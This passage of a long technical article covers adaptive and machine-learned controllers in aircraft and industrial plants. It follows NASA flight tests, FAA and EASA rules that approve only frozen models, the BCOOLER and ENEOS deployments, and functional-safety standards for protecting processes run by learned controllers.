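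The pilots also used a gunsight to track an F-18 through a 3 g turn. With the tail frozen 2 degrees from trim, adaptation worsened pilot B's rating for precise aiming from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. With the tail frozen at 4 degrees, adaptation worsened pilot A's rating from 4 to 5, but the rating improved to 3 after he flew some manoeuvres to train the network before the test.

These ratings are few and come from two pilots, who were learning as well as the network. The first time pilot A flew with the tail frozen at trim and the network off, he gave the precise task a 5 and described a "real huge PIO [pilot-induced oscillation] tendency". On a later flight he gave the same failure a 3. By then he was moving the stick diagonally without noticing, which cancelled some of the coupling and may have changed what the network learned. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots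 who have not practised on smaller failures. They also conclude that removing the oscillation may matter more than removing the coupling, because pilots adapted to the coupling better than expected.

### The destabilised aircraft

The network did better when the failure affected only pitch. The NF-15B's canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. NASA could multiply this movement by a chosen factor, where 1 was normal and negative values reversed the movement.

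In the 2006 flights, the factor went down to −0.5. With adaptation, pilot A's rating for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2, and pilot B's from 4 to 2. In the 3 g turn, however, pilot B's ratings in roll worsened by one point. The failure disturbed the aircraft less than the simulator had predicted, so there was less for the network to improve.

NASA later tested larger failures in flight. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the strength of the control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. With a factor of −1.5, a fall of about 18 per cent would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation, compared with about 44 per cent with adaptation. The figure with adaptation is close to that for much milder failures.

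The standard measure of stability applies to a controller that isn't changing, so Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate the second margin. He fixed them, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, at their average during the test. He checked the approximation with weights from different moments and found it reasonable, but the margin is still for a controller with average weights, and the aircraft may never have flown with those weights.

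The weights also failed to settle. In one test, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a steadily rising frequency. When he repeated this at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one of them reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before, but the gain had risen, which reduced the safety margin at high frequencies. Further increases could have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule did not measure that margin and could respond only once the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggested adding the margin to the rule, or letting the reference model adapt as well to lower the performance required of a damaged aircraft.

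### Correcting the learning rule

Burken and colleagues found a deeper cause of the network's excessive gain. One of its inputs was the output of the conventional feedback controller, which came from the same error as the learning signal Z. The two usually had the same sign, so their product, Z·B, kept pushing the weight in one direction.

Delay made this worse. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four or five steps, or 50 to 62.5 milliseconds, so every pilot command produced an error that learning could not remove. As the weight grew, the gain rose and the aircraft began to oscillate, which added to the error and made the weight grow faster. Eventually the oscillation could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

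The revised design, Generation 2a, replaced this input with the reference model's command, and according to the analysis an oscillation would then reduce the weight. It also replaced the many separate dead zones with one for each axis, and used the measured sideslip angle to control yaw. Two further changes acted on the learning itself:

- During large commands, the adaptation gain fell from G to G/(1 + BᵀRB), where R is a set of tuning constants. If BᵀRB is 3, for example, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed.
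- At every step, the software multiplied each weight by a number slightly below 1. If that number were 0.999, a weight that received no new learning would halve in about 9 seconds. The L term, by contrast, acts only while there is an error.

In flight, with the left stabilator frozen at trim, the pilots banked the aircraft from side to side. The largest roll error was about 14 degrees per second with no network, the same or slightly worse with the 2006 network, and 7 with Generation 2a. For precise formation flying, the pilots' average rating was 4 with no network, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with Generation 2a. The 5 is the average of a 3 from pilot A and a 7 from pilot B. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

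This was an improvement, but engineers found most of these faults by flying the earlier network, after a stability proof, extensive simulation and hardware tests had failed to prevent them.

### What NASA approved

NASA cleared the network for test flights on one research aircraft, below the speed of sound and between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The team had planned to include supersonic flight but dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources. Engaging the network with a failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and verified each selection. There was not yet an established method for approving such software, and *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) lists gaining experience for developing ways to verify it as one of the project's objectives.

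The most important safeguard was that NASA planned from the start to simulate every failure in software, without actually losing a control surface. If the network performed badly, the pilot could switch back to the conventional controller and fly an undamaged aircraft. The team ruled out larger tail failures partly because even switching back would have been too violent. On an airliner with a jammed tail, switching back would remove the network's help without fixing the jam.

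### Simpler learning on an F/A-18

In 2009, NASA asked industry and universities what it should test next. One suggestion was a simpler adaptive controller that would be easier to verify. Engineers built three versions for a modified F/A-18 and completed the test flights in January 2011. The programme involved ten flights and five pilots, according to Pavlock, Larson and Less in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*.

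*Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes controllers that no longer used neural networks. The basic version had essentially one learned number for pitch and one for roll. It multiplied the roll number by the aircraft's roll rate to get the correction, and changed the number in proportion to the roll error times the roll rate. In simulation, rapid commands made this version adapt too much. A damped version therefore restrained the learned numbers and learned more slowly during large motions, much like Generation 2a. The most complex version added a second learned number in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

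The safeguards also changed. The research computer now had a duplicate, and the floating limiter remained. Pilots flew the experiments only at speeds and altitudes where, according to the engineers' analysis, even a hardover could not overload the airframe, whatever the controller had learned.

All three versions followed the reference model more closely than the non-adaptive controller when the aircraft lost its natural damping in pitch or roll. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues also found an improvement with a frozen left stabilator, and performance generally rose with complexity. But on a healthy aircraft, the most complex version made the handling worse. A pilot rated it 5 for quickly acquiring a target, because its second learned number kept changing how the aircraft responded to his stick. The basic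 version gave only a small benefit but had no significant side effects.

The worst incident happened with the damped version, while the F/A-18 was flying in formation with a simulated loss of roll damping. The controller had already learned the correct value to cancel the failure when the F/A-18 came too close to the vortex from the lead aircraft's wingtip. The vortex pushed steadily on one wing, producing a constant roll error unrelated to damping. Within a few seconds the learned value went to zero, which brought the failure back, and then to the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the failure. A severe oscillation followed. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering steady signals out of the roll learning, as they had already done in pitch.

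Simulation missed a smaller problem because the simulations had mostly covered the test manoeuvres themselves. In flight, pilots noticed the nose bobbing while getting into position for gunsight tracking. Pavlock and colleagues recommend that simulations include the setup for manoeuvres, and that test programmes use pilots with a wide range of techniques.

In *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, Miller (2014) judges that the F/A-18 controllers achieved improvements similar to the NF-15B's with a much less complex design. He still lists the difficulty of verification and poor understanding of how adaptive controllers fail among the barriers to production use. In 2013, NASA used the same F/A-18 to test the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. When a pilot steered vigorously to get a stronger response, the controller lowered the gain as it would for a vibration, which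 worked against him. The X-15's MH-96 had a similar weakness.

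## Why aviation approves only models that have stopped learning

NASA flew its learning controllers only as experiments, but an airliner's software approval must remain valid for years of passenger service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are therefore working out how to approve models that have finished learning, and have left online learning for later.

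### From requirement to line of code

Engineers break the requirements for the whole aircraft down into requirements for each system, and then for each program. For example, the aircraft must warn its pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up. For one program this might become "sound the warning if height is below 500 feet and any wheel is not locked down". A programmer writes a few lines of code and records which requirement they implement. A tester then tries heights of 499 and 501 feet, with the wheels up and down, and with a broken height sensor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this tracing of every function to a documented requirement as the foundation of software certification. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right.

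Tracing also runs from the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires testers of the more critical programs to show that their tests have exercised all the code. A line that no test reaches suggests a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a designer can't derive a neural network's thousands of weights from the requirements above them, or show that the weights cover those requirements. Running all the code in tests also proves little, because a network that detects runways in camera images does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one image may exercise nearly every line. The FAA also expects trouble with the standard failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects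 upwards, because they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour. It considers the largest challenge to be *innocuity*, which means showing that whatever the software does beyond its intended function is harmless.

### "Learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA's roadmap, signed in July 2024, distinguishes *learned AI*, which is static during operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing while in use. These correspond to frozen models and online learning. The FAA avoided the usual terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

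A developer can assure learned AI during design, for the full range of conditions expected over the product's life. The aircraft's ordinary in-service safety programme then monitors the AI. The developer may collect operating data and train an update, but must also assure each new version. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can release updates, and wants assurance methods to include proportionate ways of handling revisions.

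Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the FAA says the safety argument has to address the learning itself. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

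The roadmap also raises an awkward question about *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler backup when the main system's output goes out of bounds. If the backup is guaranteed to be safe, why not use it all the time? One possible answer is that the backup does less, perhaps only holding the aircraft level. But then the guarantee has to cover every state in which the backup might take over, including states reached because the monitor acted too late, as the NF-15B's first monitor did in simulation.

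### EASA's limits

The second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval". It includes supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled ones, but not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It applies to applications that assist a person (Level 1) or work with one under that person's full oversight (Level 2), but not to more autonomous systems (Level 3).

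EASA also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers assign each part of an aircraft an assurance level from A to E based on the worst result of its failure: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. Initially, EASA will accept supervised learning only in components with no item at level A or B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. This excludes any frozen network whose failure could directly cause a crash, however well tested. EASA says it has little operating experience with its guidance and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available.

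### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*. It adds a second dip to the V, making a W. Engineers train a model on the way down the first dip and test it on the way up. They put the model on aircraft hardware on the way down the second dip and test it again on the way up. Ordinary parts of the system still follow the V in parallel.

One of EASA's worked examples is a visual landing aid developed with the company Daedalean. Suppose a similar aid uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway and show the pilot the path to it. Its developer would go through these steps:

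1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the AI component must do, how reliably, and in what operating conditions, such as ranges of visibility, sun angle and camera blur. One range may depend on another. For example, the aid might need better visibility when the sun is low.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images that represent those conditions, record where each came from, and keep the data for training, for tuning and for the final test apart.
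3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. **Training.** The algorithm sets the weights.
5. **Learning process verification.** They test the trained model on images it has not met, and check that small changes to an image don't produce large changes in the output.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's processor, which may store its numbers less precisely.
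7. **Verification and integration of the converted model.** They test it again on that processor, and then with the camera and display.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** People who did not do the work check that the data were sound and that the team followed the planned process.
9. **Verification of requirements.** They check the finished component against the requirements from the first step, before the tests of the whole system.

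Engineers may repeat some of these steps many times before approval, but the weights stay fixed afterward. EASA expects the system to record data in service so that the developer can monitor its performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. The recordings may show drift, but they don't change the model on the aircraft. The developer uses them as evidence about the requirements and possibly as training data for another version. EASA wants strict version control so that only tested and approved models reach service.

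### One update, from the first warning to release

Suppose the developer requires that the aid miss the runway on fewer than one approach in 1,000. In its first year, the fleet flies 40,000 approaches. The developer compares the recordings with the aircraft's satellite positions and finds six misses, all on wet runways in low winter sun. Over the whole year, the aid easily meets its target. But only 400 approaches take place in those conditions, so its miss rate there is 1.5 per cent, or 15 times the target.

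Before any retraining, the airline can tell pilots not to use the aid on wet runways in low sun. This narrows the operating conditions without changing the approved model.

The engineers then return to the requirements, which listed wet runways and low sun only separately. They add the combination, set a target for it, and now need images of it. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence takes 3,000 approaches without a miss. At 400 a year, the fleet would need seven and a half years to supply them, with none left over for training. The developer could fly extra approaches, generate artificial images and argue that they are realistic enough, or accept the restriction permanently.

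If it gets the data, it should put all the images from any one airport into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model might pass by recognising an airport from its training data. After training, the engineers repeat the old tests as well as running the new ones, because retraining can alter weights that the model also uses in haze or bright sun. If they train ten candidates and keep the one with the best test score, that score overstates its performance, so they need another set of images for the final check. Then they convert the model, test it on the aircraft's processor and in the full system, and submit the evidence. If the regulator approves version 2, which is also frozen, the airline installs it and lifts the restriction.

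### What freezing secures

A simple formula shows what a test of a frozen model can prove. If engineers test a model on n independent cases and find an error rate e, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(20)/2n).

With 10,000 cases and a measured error rate of 1 per cent, the limit on the error rate for new data is about 2.2 per cent. This is one of the simplest *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data. EASA asks for such bounds, and lists providing them among the objectives that developers of unsupervised models can't yet reliably meet. This bound is far too loose for a target of one in 1,000, although a test with no errors allows the tighter rule of three.

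Both results, like the compressor's failure-free hours, apply only to the version tested, in service that resembles the test. Freezing the model keeps that version in use. The regulator knows which weights it approved, and every aircraft carries the same ones, so a fault on one aircraft may affect all of them. If a hundred aircraft learned separately, they would soon carry a hundred different models, and an investigator could not assume that the model from a crashed aircraft matched any of the others.

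Freezing a model does not stop drift, which can occur when an airport changes its runway lights or a lens gets scratched. EASA asks for drift detection, but detection does not correct the drift. Until the next version is ready, the whole fleet has the same weakness, and the airline can only restrict the aid's use or accept the risk. A frozen model also can't adapt to damage in flight, which NASA hoped the NF-15B's network would do.

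This trade-off works well for a landing aid, because the pilot can ignore it and the surroundings usually change over months. It works less well for a controller meant to rescue a damaged aircraft, because an update next year would be too late. But the NF-15B's mixed results don't suggest that regulators are blocking a proven remedy.

### The position in late 2026

EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Models must learn offline, and updates must go through a controlled and documented change process.

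Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not published its responses in September, so the proposal had not become a rule. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

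In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. Neither addition requires a model to keep learning in service. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval, and a frozen model can fly an aircraft with nobody aboard.

The industry standard that would give developers a detailed method is also late. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, has worked on AI since 2019. The FAA's roadmap describes the committee's planned standard as one for learned AI. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), issued that month, still listed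 the standard, ED-324, as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave June 2027 as the committee's target for a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

Approvals have also been slow. EASA's AI programme manager said its framework made a first certification possible in 2025, according to *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024). *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also by Dubois, listed the likely first candidates as systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced a certificate for a neural network in either role. Developers don't have to wait for general rules, because the FAA can agree criteria for a single project in what it calls an issue paper. The nearest thing to a precedent is ACAS X, the latest standard for systems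 that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The FAA says ACAS X replaced rules designed around scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

### Bringing operating experience back in

Engineers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, think the W-shaped process covers too little of what happens after release. In *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) propose combining the process with DevOps, a way of working in which software teams release often and use reports from operation to plan the next release. They point out that Daedalean's two joint reports with EASA did not cover changes to a model after certification.

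In their version, engineers can respond to monitoring results by revising the design of the whole system as well as retraining the model. High-level requirements stay fixed so that separately developed parts still fit together, while the detailed requirements for each part can change. They concede that this gives up a fixed list of requirements, and that aircraft hardware can't change as often as software. Their proposal would let engineers get from a problem in service to a candidate model sooner, but they would still have to wait as long for those 3,000 approaches in low winter sun.

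Operating data may be more useful for correcting the description of the operating conditions than for retraining the model. MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated, found these conditions hard to define, because judging whether a data set is complete requires knowing how often each phenomenon really occurs. Operating data can supply some of that knowledge. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (DLR, 2026) notes that EASA makes the definition of operating conditions central but gives developers no further guidance on writing one. The paper offers a standard table format for the definition.

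The feedback also depends on pilots, whose flights produce much of the data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that developers should use such data only with pilots' collective consent and only within the scope of the system's original certification. If regulators or airlines accepted the second condition, a developer might need a new agreement with the pilots before using their recordings to extend the landing aid to situations its first approval didn't cover.

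## Learned controllers in cooling plants and chemical works

Airliners are allowed to carry only frozen models, but learned models already control equipment in some buildings and factories. In one trial, engineers retrained the model every day. Plants have an advantage over aircraft because their operators can usually return to the old controller or, if that fails, stop the process.

### Google's data centres

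In 2016, Google and its AI company, DeepMind, built software that recommended settings for the cooling systems of Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators found it laborious to carry out the recommendations and asked whether software could do it. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres.

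*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, thousands of sensors sent readings to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software discarded actions with uncertain predictions and actions outside the operators' limits, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checked that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch the cooling back to conventional rules at any time.

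The energy saving, compared with performance before AI control, rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Over the same period, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data, which implies that engineers retrained the networks, but they don't give a schedule. They also confined the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted that this could reduce the savings.

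### A new model every day

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

Both sites had a chiller plant, which cools buildings by circulating cold water. Its chillers are large refrigerators that move heat from this water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. BCOOLER chose targets for the equipment, such as the temperature of each chiller's water, and conventional controllers worked to reach them. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

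1. Read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.
2. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of them within 59 fixed limits on the settings.
3. Use ten neural networks to predict, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 other quantities, such as the highest water temperature.
4. Discard any combination that might push one of those quantities past its limit.
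5. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of cases, try a promising but less certain combination instead.

The software can guarantee the limits on settings, because it never sends a setting outside them, but it can only predict whether measured quantities will stay within their limits. BCOOLER therefore added a margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F, about 7°C, and the networks predict 44.5°F on average for a combination of settings. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees, which gives 44.8°F, but fails if it is 0.8, which gives 45.3°F. The margin works only if the networks' predictions differ from one another when they are wrong. The building managers tolerated small violations, and BCOOLER broke the limits about as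 often as the old controller did.

The old controller followed fixed rules and remained in charge by default. A Trane operator had to flip a switch to let BCOOLER take over. Control returned automatically to the old controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount or found no permitted combination, and either company could also switch BCOOLER off. The engineers left one decision, how many chillers to run, to rules they had written themselves. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead.

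Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old controller running the plant on alternate days. The engineers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, especially because the engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand. The savings grew during the trial, as they had at Google, but Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed, as well as the extra data.

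*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data-centre system because no public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar. How often the model changed matters more for assurance. BCOOLER's networks trained every day on all the data collected so far, which is very frequent retraining rather than online learning. Each day's version made at most 288 decisions. By the rule of three, even a day without a violation would show only that the chance of a violation was below about 1 per cent per decision.

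### The controller chooses its own data

A controller's decisions determine which states its plant passes through, and so which states appear in the data for its next version. This limited the data available to Luo and colleagues even before BCOOLER had made any decisions. They had less than a year of records from the old controller, which always did the same thing in the same conditions. Many settings had hardly varied, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the other measurements and often did not use the settings. Their predictions matched the records well but did not help in choosing a setting.

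The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the new prediction with what they knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when a building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Some changes that improved this score increased the average prediction error, so a release test based on that error could have favoured the wrong model.

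Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of pumps affected energy use. The engineers therefore trained them only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. BCOOLER's deliberate experiments had varied the settings enough to separate their effects.

A controller trained on its own data can also preserve its mistakes. If an early version wrongly predicts that a third pump wastes energy, it won't run the pump, so it won't collect data that could correct the prediction. The 5 per cent of decisions reserved for experiments, about 14 a day, could expose such errors, but BCOOLER experimented only with combinations that it predicted would stay within the limits. It might therefore never try a safe setting that it wrongly predicted would break a limit, and so never correct the error. If it mistook an unsafe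 setting for a safe one, the error would be discovered only when the setting broke the limit.

The plant also changed during the trials. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when cleaned. Engineers several times revised the software that passed BCOOLER's choices to the equipment. Temperature sensors drifted, and one of BCOOLER's successes depended on such an error. The main supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the main sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F and avoided unnecessary cooling.

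Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, 2 degrees over the limit, until the model had adapted to the repair. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was already too warm, and this went undetected because the limit was checked using the same sensor. Water that is too warm causes some discomfort in an office, but in a chemical reactor an ordinary repair could make a learned setting dangerous.

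### Two valves on a distillation column

At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Two valves on one column affect the liquid level and how much waste heat the column can use in place of steam. Conventional controllers had failed to manage both, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. In 2022, an AI from the control-system maker Yokogawa took over adjusting the valves. Yokogawa does not say in its press releases how often the AI makes decisions.

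According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used reinforcement learning to train this AI on it, instead of letting the AI experiment on the plant. They checked the resulting model against past operating data, including its response to past problems, and then against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after this period, and within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place.

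From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The steam used to maintain the liquid level fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. This figure comes from the companies that sold and bought the system. Unlike the BCOOLER trials, this comparison did not alternate between the AI and the old method to rule out other causes.

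Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, covers his talk. By the rule of three, the 35-day test was too short to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. Four years of continuous running, about 35,000 hours, would be more than enough, but only if the same version ran throughout.

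It is unclear whether the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement said that it could, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after what seems to be the same shutdown. Plant staff were also working on another model and expected to go back to the current one if the new one didn't work. These accounts describe frozen models that engineers replace from time to time, although Yokogawa uses the phrase "self-learning AI control model".

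The staff said they had no worries about the AI, because the plant had safety equipment and they could always stop the AI. Yet during the 35 days, operators called several times to ask whether to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. A person with a stop button may not be able to tell an unfamiliar good decision from a bad one. An automatic trip avoids this problem because it acts on the state of the plant. A count of how often the column's interlocks had to act would be better evidence of safety than the steam figure, but none of these accounts includes one.

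### A trip on a tank

An independent protection layer can keep a process safe even if no one understands the main controller. Suppose a learned controller operates the inlet valve of a tank 10 m high. With the valve fully open, the level rises by at most 5 mm per second. A separate trip has its own shut-off valve and its own level sensor, which may be wrong by up to 5 cm. When the sensor reading reaches a set level, the trip closes its valve, and the inflow takes 20 seconds to stop.

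If the line is at 9.85 m, the true level when the trip acts may be as high as 9.90 m. In the next 20 seconds the level rises by at most another 10 cm, so it stops at 10.00 m, exactly at the rim. A real designer would leave some margin. The general rule is

highest trip line = tank height − sensor error − (fastest rise × shut-off time).

The formula has no term for the AI. If a fault, a bad update or something wrongly learned from recent data makes the AI hold the inlet open, the tank still won't overflow as long as the trip works. Engineers could therefore retrain the AI every day, or let it learn online, without repeating the calculation.

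Now suppose the owner connects the tank to a new shared pipe that doubles the inflow. The level can then rise by 10 mm per second, or 20 cm during the shut-off. Starting from a true level of 9.90 m, it can reach 10.10 m and overflow the tank. Neither the AI nor the trip has changed, so an inspector who tested each separately would find nothing wrong. The trip line has to come down to 9.75 m, but nobody will know to lower it unless they know that it depends on the size of the pipe.

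A capable controller can hide this problem. After a few weeks of data from the new pipe, the AI might learn to close its valve earlier and keep the level near 8 m. The trip would then not activate, perhaps for years, and its threshold would still be wrong when the AI failed.

The 5 mm figure holds whatever the AI does if it comes from the width of the pipe. If an engineer took it from operating records, it describes only how the previous controller operated. Staff at Yokkaichi pointed out that their AI can operate two valves at once, which a person cannot, so the fastest rise recorded under human control might be too low for a controller that can open both together.

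### Where the standards put AI

*Functional safety* is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems such as the trip working correctly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC usually called TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

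A familiar problem is that a model which keeps improving is no longer the one engineers tested. TR 5469 warns of another, which is that more data may not help with rare dangers. If common conditions dominate the new data, the model can become biased toward them and away from less frequent but critical ones. For example, a controller that keeps a tank's level near the middle produces thousands of hours of data there and almost none near the rim.

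The report offers an example of a classification by how the AI relates to the safety function. Applied to the tank, it looks like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank | Learning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions | AI decides when to shut off the inflow | During development only |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no such decisions | AI checks the trip's sensor for faults | During development only |
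| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | AI helps engineers choose the trip line | During development only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI changes how often the trip has to act | During development only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | AI fully separated from the trip | Online learning possible |

A second scale divides the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Class III technology therefore has no accepted route to approval at levels A to C. At level D, the existing principles apply to all three classes because safety doesn't depend on the AI at that level.

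Placing the tank's controller at level D is harder than it looks, because the AI can change how often the trip is needed. The trip stops an overflow whatever the AI does, but suppose the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. If the AI lets the tank fill to the trip line once a year, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the AI learns to run the tank fuller and reaches the line every day, the tank overflows about once every 1,000 days, which is less than three years. TR 5469 lists an AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C, where online learning is not allowed.

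To justify level D, the owner would have to either control the demand rate by some means outside the AI or design the trip for the highest demand rate the AI could cause. The outside control could be a fixed device that closes the inlet at 9 m, well before the trip has to act. Running the AI and the trip on separate computers would not be enough, because the AI's control of the tank would still affect how often the trip has to act.

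*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) proposes an AI that predicts how leaking gas will spread, to help operators understand the situation. The paper assigns the AI to level D, which it says permits online updating, because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI. The argument is sound for the automatic shutdown, but if the site also relies on operators to act first, a falsely reassuring prediction could delay them and make the shutdown more likely to be needed.

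TR 5469 describes methods but does not require them. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have a part devoted to requirements. That part also covers conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and engineers will have to apply it together with existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October.

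### What a protection layer needs

A protection layer needs a measurable limit. The tank's trip needs only the level, but protection for a robot working beside a person depends on where the person is and where both are about to move. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes such a case from a project for the Japanese company Hitachi that ended in March 2025. A simulated robot arm had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person reached into the same space. The researchers surrounded the learned planner with checks based on the designs in TR 5469 and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios.

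Each check made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the checks sometimes stopped the robot when it would have finished safely without them, a loss of productivity the researchers judged acceptable. TR 5469 warns that, in the extreme case, simple limits restrict an AI so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter and brings no benefit. Lowering the tank's trip line from 9.85 m to 9.75 m loses only 10 cm of storage, but a robot that must stop whenever a person might move unexpectedly could lose much more.

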